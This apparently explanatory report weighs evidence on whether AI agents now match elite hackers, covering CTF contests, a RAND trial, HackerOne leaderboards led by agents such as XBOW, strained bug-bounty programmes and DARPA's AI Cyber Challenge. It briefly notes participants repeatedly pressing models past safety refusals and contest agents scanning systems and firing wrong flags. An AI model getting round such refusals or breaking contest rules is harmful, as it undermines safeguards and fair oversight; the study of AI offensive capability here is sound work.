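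Two puzzles from the DEF CON qualifier in May 2026 show how hard it can be to separate human skill from AI skill. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) is an account by members of a joint Brazilian team that came 28th of 686. One puzzle was a radio recording that supposedly came from a classroom answering system. The team's people assumed the signal must identify the students, found nothing, and handed the search to AI agents, which tried many ways of decoding it and also failed. Each tone stood for a single character of the message. Another team solved the puzzle, but its story had misled both the people and the agents on the Brazilian team.

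The other puzzle consisted of photographs of paper strips printed with network data, but the crucial login code was missing. People copied out the strips by hand. One of them then realised that a checksum elsewhere in the data, a number computed from the whole message, sharply limited what the missing code could be. An agent worked out the exact time of the message, which the calculation also needed. Both contributions were necessary, so crediting only the people or only the AI would be misleading.

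The range of puzzles that AI cannot solve has been shrinking quickly. By December 2025, agents could reportedly solve hxp's cryptography puzzles unaided. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), by a former player for the leading team TheHackersCrew, says that GPT-5.5 can solve some memory-exploitation puzzles in Hack The Box's highest difficulty class from a single prompt. Debono thinks that models from GPT-5.5 onwards can solve medium-hard puzzles in one go. These are experienced players' impressions, without success rates. Both players also accept that AI still could not solve the hardest puzzles, though they were writing months before OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

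### The strongest human fields

The DEF CON final brings together the winners of hard qualifying rounds. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) describes it as widely considered the most prestigious CTF. In August 2026, the team Blue Water won with 578,103 points, ahead of 0x4b52 with 454,797 and SuperDiceCodeLovers with 425,686. All three teams included students or alumni of Georgia Tech, which published the scores.

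The rules for the 2026 qualifier allowed AI as long as people led the work, according to CloudLabs UFSCar. Georgia Tech does not say whether the same rule applied in the final or how much AI the finalists used. Blue Water may have used AI, so its win is weak evidence that unaided people still beat AI. Georgia Tech's account also includes no score for an AI agent competing alone, so the results don't show how an autonomous agent would have ranked.

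An autonomous agent appeared at the July 2026 final of Codegate, a South Korean contest that attracted more than 3,300 competitors from 88 countries. BunkyoWesterns, one of the teams that combined to form Blue Water, won the open division. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and the contest's organisers built the agent, called "AI Hacker", which looked for flaws and repaired them while human experts competed. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) calls the agent a special guest and reports neither a score nor a rank for it, so its appearance is not evidence of elite skill.

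### Contests against live opponents

DEF CON's final is an attack-and-defence contest, which could favour people in ways that puzzles do not, because a rival team may repair a flaw minutes after first losing a flag through it. In 2026 the organisers added a rule that let teams win back some of the points lost for a stolen flag if they could find that flag in recorded network traffic. Teams had to work out how to exploit this rule during the event, without years of published examples.

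Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend moving to attack-and-defence contests because they consider adaptive reasoning and resilience "uniquely human, for now". But all five contests they report were puzzle contests, so the placings cannot show whether this is true. Debono also warns that attack-and-defence rankings have their own distortions. Teams can gain by automatically reusing exploits that rivals fire at them, or by disguising repaired programs so that rivals cannot study them, and AI could speed up both tactics.

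College defence contests, in which students protect a network from professional attackers, provide some evidence of how AI performs against live opponents. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in a qualifier in February 2025 and sixth of nine in the regional final that followed. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that a team made up entirely of Anthropic's AI came seventh of 11 in a 2026 contest. The AI team had up to 32 agents, while each student team had eight members.

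The AI and the students faced slightly different tests. Anthropic says the attackers went after Claude less aggressively than after the students in the 2025 qualifier, and that Claude did not have to defend physical devices such as security cameras in the regional final. In the 2026 contest, two attackers using AI agents attacked the AI team, while their colleagues attacked the students. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026) describes a more even comparison at a regional final in March 2026, where a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents defended the same systems and received the same tasks as the students. All these contests compare AI with good college teams and test defence, so even a win would not show that AI can attack as well as an elite hacker.

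### Human scores that include AI

Students are also a less reliable benchmark because they use AI themselves. Carnegie Mellon CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut* found changes in how participants in a student contest solved puzzles, and concludes that AI help is the most plausible main cause. In 2026, the contest's logs recorded agents that scanned its systems and submitted wrong flags faster than a person could. The organisers disqualified some of the participants involved. An AI agent that ranks highly in such a contest may be outperforming other participants' agents.

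Some organisers have tried to preserve a ranking of human players. UMassCTF created an "Old Fashioned" division in response to autonomous agents, and sylvie, an organiser of RITSEC 2026, describes that contest's attempt to enforce a ban on language models. The organisers of LakeCTF, a Swiss contest, also ban them, but admit in *The no-LLM policy* that they cannot fully enforce the ban because players use their own computers and could run a model on them.

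Organisers can watch players more closely at an on-site event. LakeCTF's 2026 final, held at the Swiss university EPFL, strictly banned AI. Ten teams, with 80 people in total, had eight hours to work on about 20 puzzles. If an organiser gave an autonomous agent the same puzzles and time limit before anyone published solutions, its score could be compared directly with those of strong teams working without AI.

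## Whether AI replaces expert hackers or speeds them up

AI can help a novice complete an attack they couldn't have completed before, which researchers call uplift. It can also speed up an expert who could have done the work anyway, or work autonomously, with no skilled hacker taking part. Contest scores rarely separate these effects, because a flag earns the same points no matter who or what found it.

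The parity and speed-up views disagree about whether the hardest tasks still need an expert to steer the model. Finding out requires comparing people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on the same tasks. Few studies include all three, and most of the human participants have been students or amateurs.

### RAND's trial and retest

The strongest evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, ran for AISI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 participants worked on hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half had AI tools, and the models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds, but RAND was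 studying attackers below expert level.

Participants attempted three attack chains, each a complete attack with several steps. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. However, almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so the trial had little chance of detecting whether AI affected completion of those chains.

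On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. It helped novices most with the first questions, perhaps by teaching them the basics or encouraging them to continue. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. Safeguards led a model to refuse a request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

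RAND then gave the same challenges to newer models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

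The improvement in the retest could come from either of two changes. The models were newer, and they could act on their own, whereas participants in the trial had used chatbots and had to carry out the advice themselves. One model also built on progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money, so some of the times and costs may be too low for a fresh target.

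Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do these tasks. That is plausible, but it is not really uplift in the usual sense, because the novice does almost nothing after starting the program. The retest is mainly evidence that the agents can complete tasks on their own that defeat non-experts, against undefended targets. It does not establish how the same agents would compare with elite hackers, but it does show how quickly a finding of "no significant uplift" can go out of date.

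### NeuroGrid and the selection problem

NeuroGrid, the November 2025 event at which CAI beat the other AI entrants, included much stronger human players. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 AI-agent teams, whose human members could oversee the agents, with 958 human-only teams. Every team attempted at least one of the 36 puzzles, which covered nine fields and four difficulty levels. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

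| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human teams | AI teams' speed relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% of each group | 2.84 times | Not given |
| Top 10% of each group | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% of each group | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

AI teams had a 2.4-fold advantage on very easy puzzles, 3.89-fold on medium ones and 2.97-fold on hard ones. Hack The Box concludes that AI makes elite players much faster but not much more capable. The best human team earned a perfect score and no AI team did, which fits this conclusion.

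But the teams chose which group to join. A human team could enter on a whim and give up after one puzzle. An AI team needed some technical skill to connect an agent to the contest platform, and the $50,000 winner's prize attracted professional developers such as Alias Robotics. Many AI teams might therefore have beaten the average human team even without their agents. When Hack The Box counts only teams that solved at least one puzzle, the average solve rates are 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7 instead of 3.2.

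Part of that drop may come from how Hack The Box calculates the larger figure. It averages the ratio of AI to human solve rates across puzzles, so a puzzle that hardly anyone solves can affect the result as much as one that hundreds of teams solve. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one puzzle, while 5% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 5, so the average is 3.5, although the AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many puzzles overall.

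Comparing the top 5% of each group doesn't remove the selection problem. It compares about six AI teams with about 48 human teams, and if the AI group contained more professionals, so did its top 5%. Comparing only the best team from each group has the opposite bias and favors the humans, because an exceptional team is more likely to turn up among 958 human teams than among 120 AI teams.

It is also unclear whether the AI teams' results reflect people using AI or AI working nearly unaided, because NeuroGrid included both. Hack The Box calls the teams "AI-augmented" and stresses human oversight, but the amount of human help varied, and 0ca mostly left the agents alone.

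The speed figures are less certain than they look, partly because they count only the teams that solved each puzzle. An agent that failed after ten hours doesn't raise its group's time. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average across all solving teams, while Hack The Box's medians show them 43% faster. A few very slow teams might explain the disagreement, since they would raise the mean without moving the median. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) also reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams with AI. Both Hack The Box's figures and Help Net Security's account show a speed advantage for the top AI teams.

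Large speed ratios can also come from easy tasks. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAI was 11 times faster than human experts across 54 puzzles. People spent about 237 hours, two-thirds of their total time, on puzzles rated "very easy" and about seven hours on those rated "easy", so the human times must reflect something besides difficulty. On the two hardest levels together, CAI took 15.3 hours and people took 12.7. CAI's developers say that it matched human speed but not human strategic reasoning.

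### People and agents with the same models

A 24-hour university contest allowed a closer comparison, because people and agents had the same new puzzles and access to the same models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the contest's 95 participants. Most were undergraduates, 17 had never played a CTF, and only three counted as experts based on their self-rated skills. The 17 puzzles were worth a total of 7,700 points, and two or three approached DEF CON difficulty. Participants in the study could use an assistant that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5.

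The researchers also ran four autonomous agents with each of those models. The strongest, a company's private agent using Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 puzzles in about four hours of running time, at a cost of $96.32. Its score of 4,900 points would have put it second among the top ten human teams. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, the same as the third-placed human team.

These were the best of 12 combinations, and each agent had up to three tries at a puzzle. The choice of model mattered a lot, since the winning agent scored only 1,100 points with Haiku 3.5. Still, the best agents beat most teams, even though many people in the competition had the same models to help them.

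The way participants used the AI may explain this. Before the contest, 80% expected to work with it by trial and error, but the chat logs show that they most often pasted in a whole puzzle and asked for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it at once and pasted back the output, with a median delay of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. Many participants were slowly passing commands and output between the model and the computer, whereas an agent runs the commands itself and reads the full output.

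Experienced AI users succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome the researchers could establish, compared with 27% for inexperienced users. The strongest players gave the model their hypotheses, observations and relevant error messages. Weaker players sometimes kept resubmitting the same puzzle, hoping for a better answer.

The study also contains some evidence of uplift. Among participants with little CTF knowledge but a lot of experience using AI for security puzzles, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Among those with neither, 85% solved one puzzle or none. The groups were small, and participants rated their own expertise. Those who had used AI a lot may also have been better programmers, so their scores don't isolate the effect of AI.

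### Whether an expert still improves the result

After the agent failed on five puzzles, Tang and colleagues asked its developers to retry them with a person guiding the agent. Together, the person and the agent solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, enough for first place.

One of the two was a compiled program that opened a window and asked for a password. The agent's machine had no display, so the program would not run, and the agent used up its whole budget trying to fix this. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to study the code without running it. The person also gave it a list of common passwords that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to examine more of the program. The agent then found the calculation it needed to recover the flag.

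Some of this help required judgement, particularly seeing that the agent was stuck on the wrong problem. But anyone could have supplied the blocked file, and the agent might not have needed the first hint if its machine had a display. The test also didn't give the agent the same extra time without a person, and another unaided attempt might have solved one of the puzzles too.

A 2025 student contest offers similar evidence. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 teams that had ten days to solve 16 puzzles. The 17 teams that worked with a model step by step solved 2.7 on average, the two that used autonomous agents solved 5.5, and the three that combined agents with human help solved 7.7. The autonomous agents solved none of the reverse engineering puzzles, while the combined teams solved 44% of them on average.

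The smaller groups had only two and three teams, so one unusually good team could have produced much of the difference. The teams also picked their own methods, and the more skilled ones may have chosen to build agents and supervise them. One of the step-by-step teams solved eight puzzles, more than either autonomous agent.

Both contests used 2025 models, and better models may need less help. Agents had caught up considerably by late 2026. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research published that November, concludes that agents can find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human intervention. It rates their work in finding and confirming flaws as correct to an expert standard. This is strong evidence that an expert is no longer always necessary, but a model that works well alone may still find more flaws, or waste less time, with an expert's guidance.

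Experienced researchers have also reported using agents on difficult targets. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe using agents to look for flaws in Windows drivers, device firmware, and the kernels of Linux and Apple's operating systems. They found that one repeated workflow carried over to all of these targets. They think agents can make older methods less dependent on human expertise. But the paper is an account of their experience, so it can't show how much their own skill contributed to the results.

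Few researchers have studied whether AI replaces expert hackers or speeds them up. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey published in August, found fully autonomous workflows in 95% of the papers it covered and interactive or collaborative ones in only 3%. Contest data cannot easily answer the question either, because strong teams may be more likely to use agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges this limit in its 2026 benchmark.

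None of these studies randomly assigned elite hackers to steer a model of GPT-6 Astra's class and compared the results with the model alone, so it is unclear whether the best experts still add much to the best models. The 2025 contests suggest that experts probably added something then, mainly by noticing dead ends and supplying context.

A fair experiment would also have to spend as much on the model working alone as on the expert and model together. UK AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, without any technical skill from the operator. Eight hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs $800, more than eight times what it cost to run the best agent on all 17 puzzles at the university contest, so the model working alone should get an extra $800 of computing. If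 it still failed on tasks that the expert and model solved together, the expert would be adding something that more computing could not replace.

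## What the top place on a bug-bounty leaderboard measured

In June 2025 XBOW, an AI penetration tester from a start-up of the same name, took first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes for other organisations. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said that no company's AI product had topped that board before, according to *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. But HackerOne ranks hackers by their total points across their reports, so a hacker can reach the top by finding a few severe flaws or many ordinary ones.

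### How HackerOne keeps score

Every hacker starts with 100 points, according to HackerOne's help page *Reputation*. A report earns seven points when the company that receives it accepts it as a real problem ("triaged") or fixes it ("resolved"). An "informative" report, which describes something the company doesn't intend to act on, earns nothing. A hacker loses five points for a report with no valid flaw and ten for spam. Reporting a flaw that someone else has already reported usually earns little or nothing.

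A bounty earns between 10 and 50 points, depending on how the payment compares with that programme's own average. A payment at least one standard deviation above the average earns 50 points. So $1,000 from a programme that normally pays $200 can earn twice as many points as $10,000 from one that normally pays $9,000. The points are therefore a poor measure of how hard the target was.

HackerOne also calculates two averages, defined in its *Expanding Reputation*. Signal is a hacker's average score per report and shows how often the reports are valid. Impact is the average score per bounty, from 0 to 50, and roughly indicates severity. But the main leaderboard ranks hackers by total points, which keep growing as long as a hacker keeps sending valid reports.

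HackerOne's *Leaderboards* also lists rankings by country, type of flaw, type of target and newcomer status, each for a chosen period. The country boards include only hackers who have entered a country in their profiles, so XBOW's top place on the US board for one quarter of 2025 means that it outscored the hackers who had chosen to be listed as American.

In August, XBOW's head of security, Nico Waisman, announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that the system had also come first worldwide for the second quarter. This is the company's own claim, as Prins confirmed only its place on the US leaderboard.

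### How XBOW found its flaws

HackerOne's customers had hundreds of thousands of possible targets, far more than a start-up had the resources to test. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company chose among them. Language models, with some help from staff, read each programme's rules. Software then scored the websites on signals such as login forms, firewalls and the number of pages and functions XBOW could reach. It also compared text and screenshots to group near-identical sites, so that XBOW would not waste effort on copies.

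XBOW could test thousands of web applications at once, without seeing their source code. Oege de Moor, the company's founder, told CyberScoop in *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that a person gave the system a web address, and sometimes login details, and it did the rest. Each task had a time limit. If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers saw this as a sign that the model needed adjusting.

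Language models often report flaws that don't exist, so XBOW built automatic checks, called validators, to test each claim. One common web flaw, cross-site scripting, lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. To confirm it, a validator opened the page in an automated browser and checked whether the code ran. Some validators used a language model, but Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor at New York University who helped lead the work, argued for fixed checks instead. "Hopefully, I've given you lots of good reasons not to trust language models" on this point, he said in NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

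XBOW's security staff reviewed every report before submitting it, because HackerOne required this for automated tools. XBOW calls the findings "fully automated", which seems fair for the discovery itself. But the company doesn't say how many findings its reviewers rejected, so the public record reflects the combined work of the system and a team of security experts.

### What became of 1,060 reports

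XBOW gives its total as "nearly 1,060" submissions, although the outcomes it lists add up to 1,044:

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12.5% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29.0% |
| New | 33 | 3.2% |
| Pending review | 125 | 12.0% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 19.9% |
| Informative | 209 | 20.0% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% |

Companies had therefore accepted 433 reports, which was 41.5% of the total and 48.9% of the 886 they had already judged. If they accepted every undecided report, the share of the total would rise to 56.6%. Programme owners or XBOW's staff had closed 245 reports as informative or not applicable, which contradicts XBOW's statement that owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue.

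XBOW was probably right more often than the accepted share suggests. Many duplicates are real flaws, and counting them all would raise the share to 72% of judged reports. XBOW says many of the reports marked informative described flaws that a programme's rules excluded, such as those in another company's software. But a duplicate is poor evidence of rare skill, because someone else already knew about the flaw.

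The share of XBOW's reports that were accepted also depended heavily on which programme received them. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne* noted that Disney had accepted 22 of 24 closed reports and AT&T only 3 of 43. Others replied that Disney's programme paid no bounties and covered more sites, while AT&T's excluded more kinds of report.

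Over the previous 90 days, programme owners had rated 54 of XBOW's submissions critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. About a third were high or critical, and 59% were medium. These 885 ratings are more than twice the number of XBOW's reports that companies had ever accepted, so at least half must be for reports that were still undecided or had been rejected. Some of the 54 critical ratings may therefore be for flaws that companies had not confirmed.

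### Whether volume explains the ranking

Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. CyberScoop reports a reputation score of around 17 for XBOW, but this must be its Impact score, since total reputation starts at 100. Under HackerOne's current rules, a bounty slightly below a programme's average earns 15 points and one above it earns 25. A score of around 17 suggests that XBOW mostly earned ordinary bounties, although the first ten bounties in any programme earn only 10 points each and may have lowered its average.

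Ordinary reports can still add up. At seven points each, 433 accepted reports would earn about 3,000 points before any bounties. A specialist who earned the maximum of 57 points for every report would need about 53 reports to match that.

Many of XBOW's rivals may also have been weak. A Hacker News commenter wrote that most HackerOne programmes pay little and attract few leading hackers, who prefer to develop new attack techniques or take well-paid jobs at technology companies. XBOW's figures partly support this. Most of its 303 triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which generally don't pay for reports, so these programmes accounted for more than a third of all the reports that companies accepted from XBOW.

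XBOW's rank also depended on the kinds of flaw it looked for. Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws tools like XBOW find are relatively easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. De Moor admitted to Bloomberg that XBOW did poorly when a flaw came from a product's design. On a medical website, someone had to tell it that prescriptions were private. It did not infer that a pharmacist may see many patients' prescriptions but one patient may not see another's.

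XBOW's defenders can answer part of this criticism well. The targets were live systems that XBOW knew nothing about beforehand, and their owners decided which reports to accept. XBOW also found a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that employees use to connect remotely to company networks. The flaw affected more than 2,000 machines. De Moor disputed that the system found only simple flaws. He put its rate of false findings at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw, and companies or XBOW's own staff closed only 3.4% of its reports as not applicable. Even the commenter who dismissed the ranking as "a bit of a marketing gimmick" thought it was important that AI could find easy bugs cheaply with few false alarms.

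These replies answer the charge that XBOW reached the top by sending junk. But XBOW picked the targets likely to give the best return on its effort, so the replies don't show that it could beat a leading specialist on a target someone else chose. The ranking is much better evidence for the speed-up view than for the parity view, although Waisman concluded that AI can "perform at the highest level of security research".

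Waisman gave that conclusion as the reason to stop competing for rank. He wrote that XBOW would concentrate on helping customers test software before release, and would use HackerOne mainly to try out experimental features. Cost may have made the decision easier. De Moor had told CyberScoop that the system had so far earned less in bounties than it cost to run, and the company had by then raised $75 million from investors.

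### More agents and more first places

Soon after XBOW's success, HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced separate rankings for individuals and for "collectives", including AI-powered ones. Since May 2026, HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) have required companies to identify themselves and use labelled accounts. An agent that leads the business leaderboard today has therefore beaten other companies, not the best individual hunters.

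When HackerOne split the leaderboards, Prins said that individuals were still finding most of the high-impact flaws. That was almost inevitable, because agents sent so few reports. HackerOne (2025) counted just over 560 valid reports from fully autonomous agents in its annual review, while the next edition, HackerOne (2026), drew on 92,194 valid reports from all sources. To compare skill, HackerOne would at least have to publish severity per report.

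Several companies have since advertised high leaderboard rankings. Shinobi (2026) says it led the business board on 10 August 2026, with more than 80% of its reports accepted and the rest duplicates. It lists 161 flaws, of which 113 involved missing permission checks, bypassed logins or identifiers that users could change to reach other people's records. Another 17 were errors in business logic. These flaws resemble the prescription problem that XBOW failed on in 2025, so that weakness seems to have shrunk considerably. Staff still defined each target's limits and checked every flaw by hand, and no outsider has confirmed the figures.

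An agent can also rank high with few accepted reports. FireCompass (2026), another security company, ran an agent on HackerOne from April to July 2026 and came third on the US leaderboard when it was filtered to businesses and web applications. In its main quarter, the agent filed 150 reports. When FireCompass published its results, companies had accepted 19 (12.7%), 58 were duplicates, and 18 were still open. At the company's stated budget of $5,000 a month, each accepted report cost about $790 in computing, not counting staff time.

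FireCompass blames the duplicates on slow human review, saying it paid for only one shift a day and rivals filed first. That is plausible, but flaws that several competitors find within hours of each other probably don't require an elite hacker.

### Bounty programmes under strain

By 2026 anyone could run such a search, and programmes had to deal with the results. HackerOne dates the change to February, when more capable models arrived. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that submissions in the third quarter were 130% higher than a year earlier. HackerOne now checks the identity of everyone who submits to a bounty programme, and its own AI agents handle close to half of all reports, closing clear duplicates and spam without human involvement. The software company Elastic (2026) received over 1,390 reports in six months, more than in the previous two years combined, and built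 an agent whose verdicts match its engineers' 85% of the time.

Platforms for cryptocurrency software have seen similar growth. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) describes the most direct response, from the developers of Firedancer, a program that helps run the Solana network. They require anyone seeking a bounty to first destroy one unit of Solana's currency, even if the report turns out to be a duplicate.

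Valid reports can overwhelm a programme too. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid more than $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012, stopped taking new submissions in 2026. HackerOne said AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The programming platform Node.js then paused its own bounty, which the Internet Bug Bounty had funded.

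The curl project, whose data-transfer tool runs on billions of devices, stopped offering rewards for bug reports at the start of February 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed a stream of worthless AI reports. In March the project went back to taking reports through HackerOne. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the worthless reports had gone by April, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all of them showed signs of AI. About 15 or 16% described real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before the AI flood, and many more of the others pointed to ordinary bugs.

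Stenberg's reports improved after the rewards ended and just as better models appeared, so either change could explain the improvement. Google's experience suggests that better models were not enough. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its bounty for open-source software, and said that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. Google was still offering money when those submissions arrived, and a careless hunter with a capable model could send hundreds of guesses at very little cost.

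## What DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research. Competitors built autonomous systems that searched open-source code for vulnerabilities, proved they existed and wrote patches. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. The finalists all had to search the same software with the same budget, whereas bug-bounty hunters can pick the targets that suit them.

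### The rules of the final

The final lasted about 143 hours, with no human intervention. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for language models. The organisers took 53 tasks from real C and Java projects, such as the network analyser Wireshark, and scored 48 of them. Of the scored tasks, 16 covered a project's whole code and 32 covered only a recent change, as if a developer had just submitted it. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the flaw did not have to be in the new lines, because a change can expose an old flaw elsewhere.

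The fullest account of the contest is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a 2026 study by Zhang, Park and colleagues. Several of them belonged to the winning team, which helped fund the work, but others were organisers or members of two other finalist teams. They report that the organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that language models could not recall the answers from training. Eight tasks had no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems would find real ones.

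A system could earn up to two points for a proof of vulnerability (an input that makes the program crash or misbehave), six for a patch, and one for judging whether another tool's warning described a real flaw. It could also gain or lose seven points by linking a flaw's proof, patch and warning in one report. Most awards fell to half their value by the deadline. The organisers also multiplied a system's points on each task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of its submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13% of its points.

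### Fuzzing, program analysis and language models

All seven systems used fuzzers. A modern fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, changes them at random and runs the program on each result. It records which parts of the code each input reached, keeps the inputs that reached something new, and changes those again. Over millions of runs, it reaches code deeper in the program. Checks called sanitizers stop the program when it makes an error such as writing past the end of a block of memory, so the fuzzer catches errors that might not otherwise cause a crash. A fuzzer also needs a harness, a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the program. The organisers supplied the harnesses for every scored task.

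A fuzzer's random changes work badly when a program accepts only a strict format. To reach one planted flaw in Apache POI, a Java library for Office files, a system had to supply a valid Excel workbook. A workbook is a compressed archive, so almost any random change damages it, and the library rejects the file before the flawed code runs. A language model can read the source code, work out the format and write a short script that builds a valid workbook for the fuzzer to use as a seed.

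Program analysis helps in other ways. Static analysis examines code without running it and flags suspicious code. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions it must meet for the program to reach a particular line, and solves them much like equations. Directed fuzzing favours inputs that bring the program closer to a chosen line.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, combined all of these with language models, as its technical report *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes. Its system, Atlantis, had several independent bug finders, which their developers deliberately designed differently. If one failed, the others could continue. The bug finder for C code relied on heavily modified fuzzers and used models sparingly, while another worked on any language and used models much more. For patching, Atlantis had eight agents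 of different designs and accepted the first patch that passed its checks, which included rerunning the crashing input. Team Atlanta says that small models such as GPT-4o-mini often did better than larger ones on its specialised tasks.

Theori, a security company, relied mostly on models. Its system, RoboDuck, also ran fuzzers, but Theori (2025) says it was the only entry with a complete method for producing proofs without fuzzing or symbolic execution. According to *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison by the second-place team, Trail of Bits, static analysis tools first listed thousands of possible flaws, and model agents reasoned about which were real. One agent then looked for a way to reach the suspect line, and another tried to trigger the flaw.

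Theori's RoboDuck could also patch flaws it had not managed to trigger, and Team Atlanta credits it with three correct patches of this kind. But guessing hurt its score, because fewer than a third of its patches were correct. Without the accuracy penalty, Theori would have scored 16.3 more points and finished second. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors to bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks, which suggests a risky strategy more than a generally weak system.

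| Team | Final score | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Patches correct | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 83.8% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 79.2% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 31.7% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 23.3% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 100% | $57,800 |
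| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 75.0% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 33.3% | $7,800 |

Theori scored 6.6 points for every $1,000 it spent, compared with 3.8 for Team Atlanta. It also earned the most points for finding flaws in Java code, where fuzzing alone did poorly.

### What the systems found

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA has published two sets of percentages for this result. The slides that programme manager Andrew Carney showed at the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give 77% found and 61% patched, out of 70 planted flaws. DARPA's press release, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), gives 86% and 68%. According to an editor's note, the contest's administrator had reviewed the tasks and concluded that they contained 63 planted flaws. The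 release also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified"; the systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

In the 2024 semifinal, the AI systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The average time to patch fell from two hours in the semifinal to 45 minutes in the final.

These totals combine the results of seven systems. Team Atlanta, the winner, submitted 43 correct proofs, the most of any team, so no single system proved more than 43 of the 63 planted flaws.

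The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. Maintainers had found and fixed one of the flaws in parallel. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws and 12 patches without explaining the difference. Their list is mostly arithmetic overflows and inputs that crash a program or exhaust its memory. They describe only two as buffer overflows, the kind of memory error that attackers have often used to take control of a machine. Most of the flaws would probably be of little use to an elite attacker.

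### What a success cost

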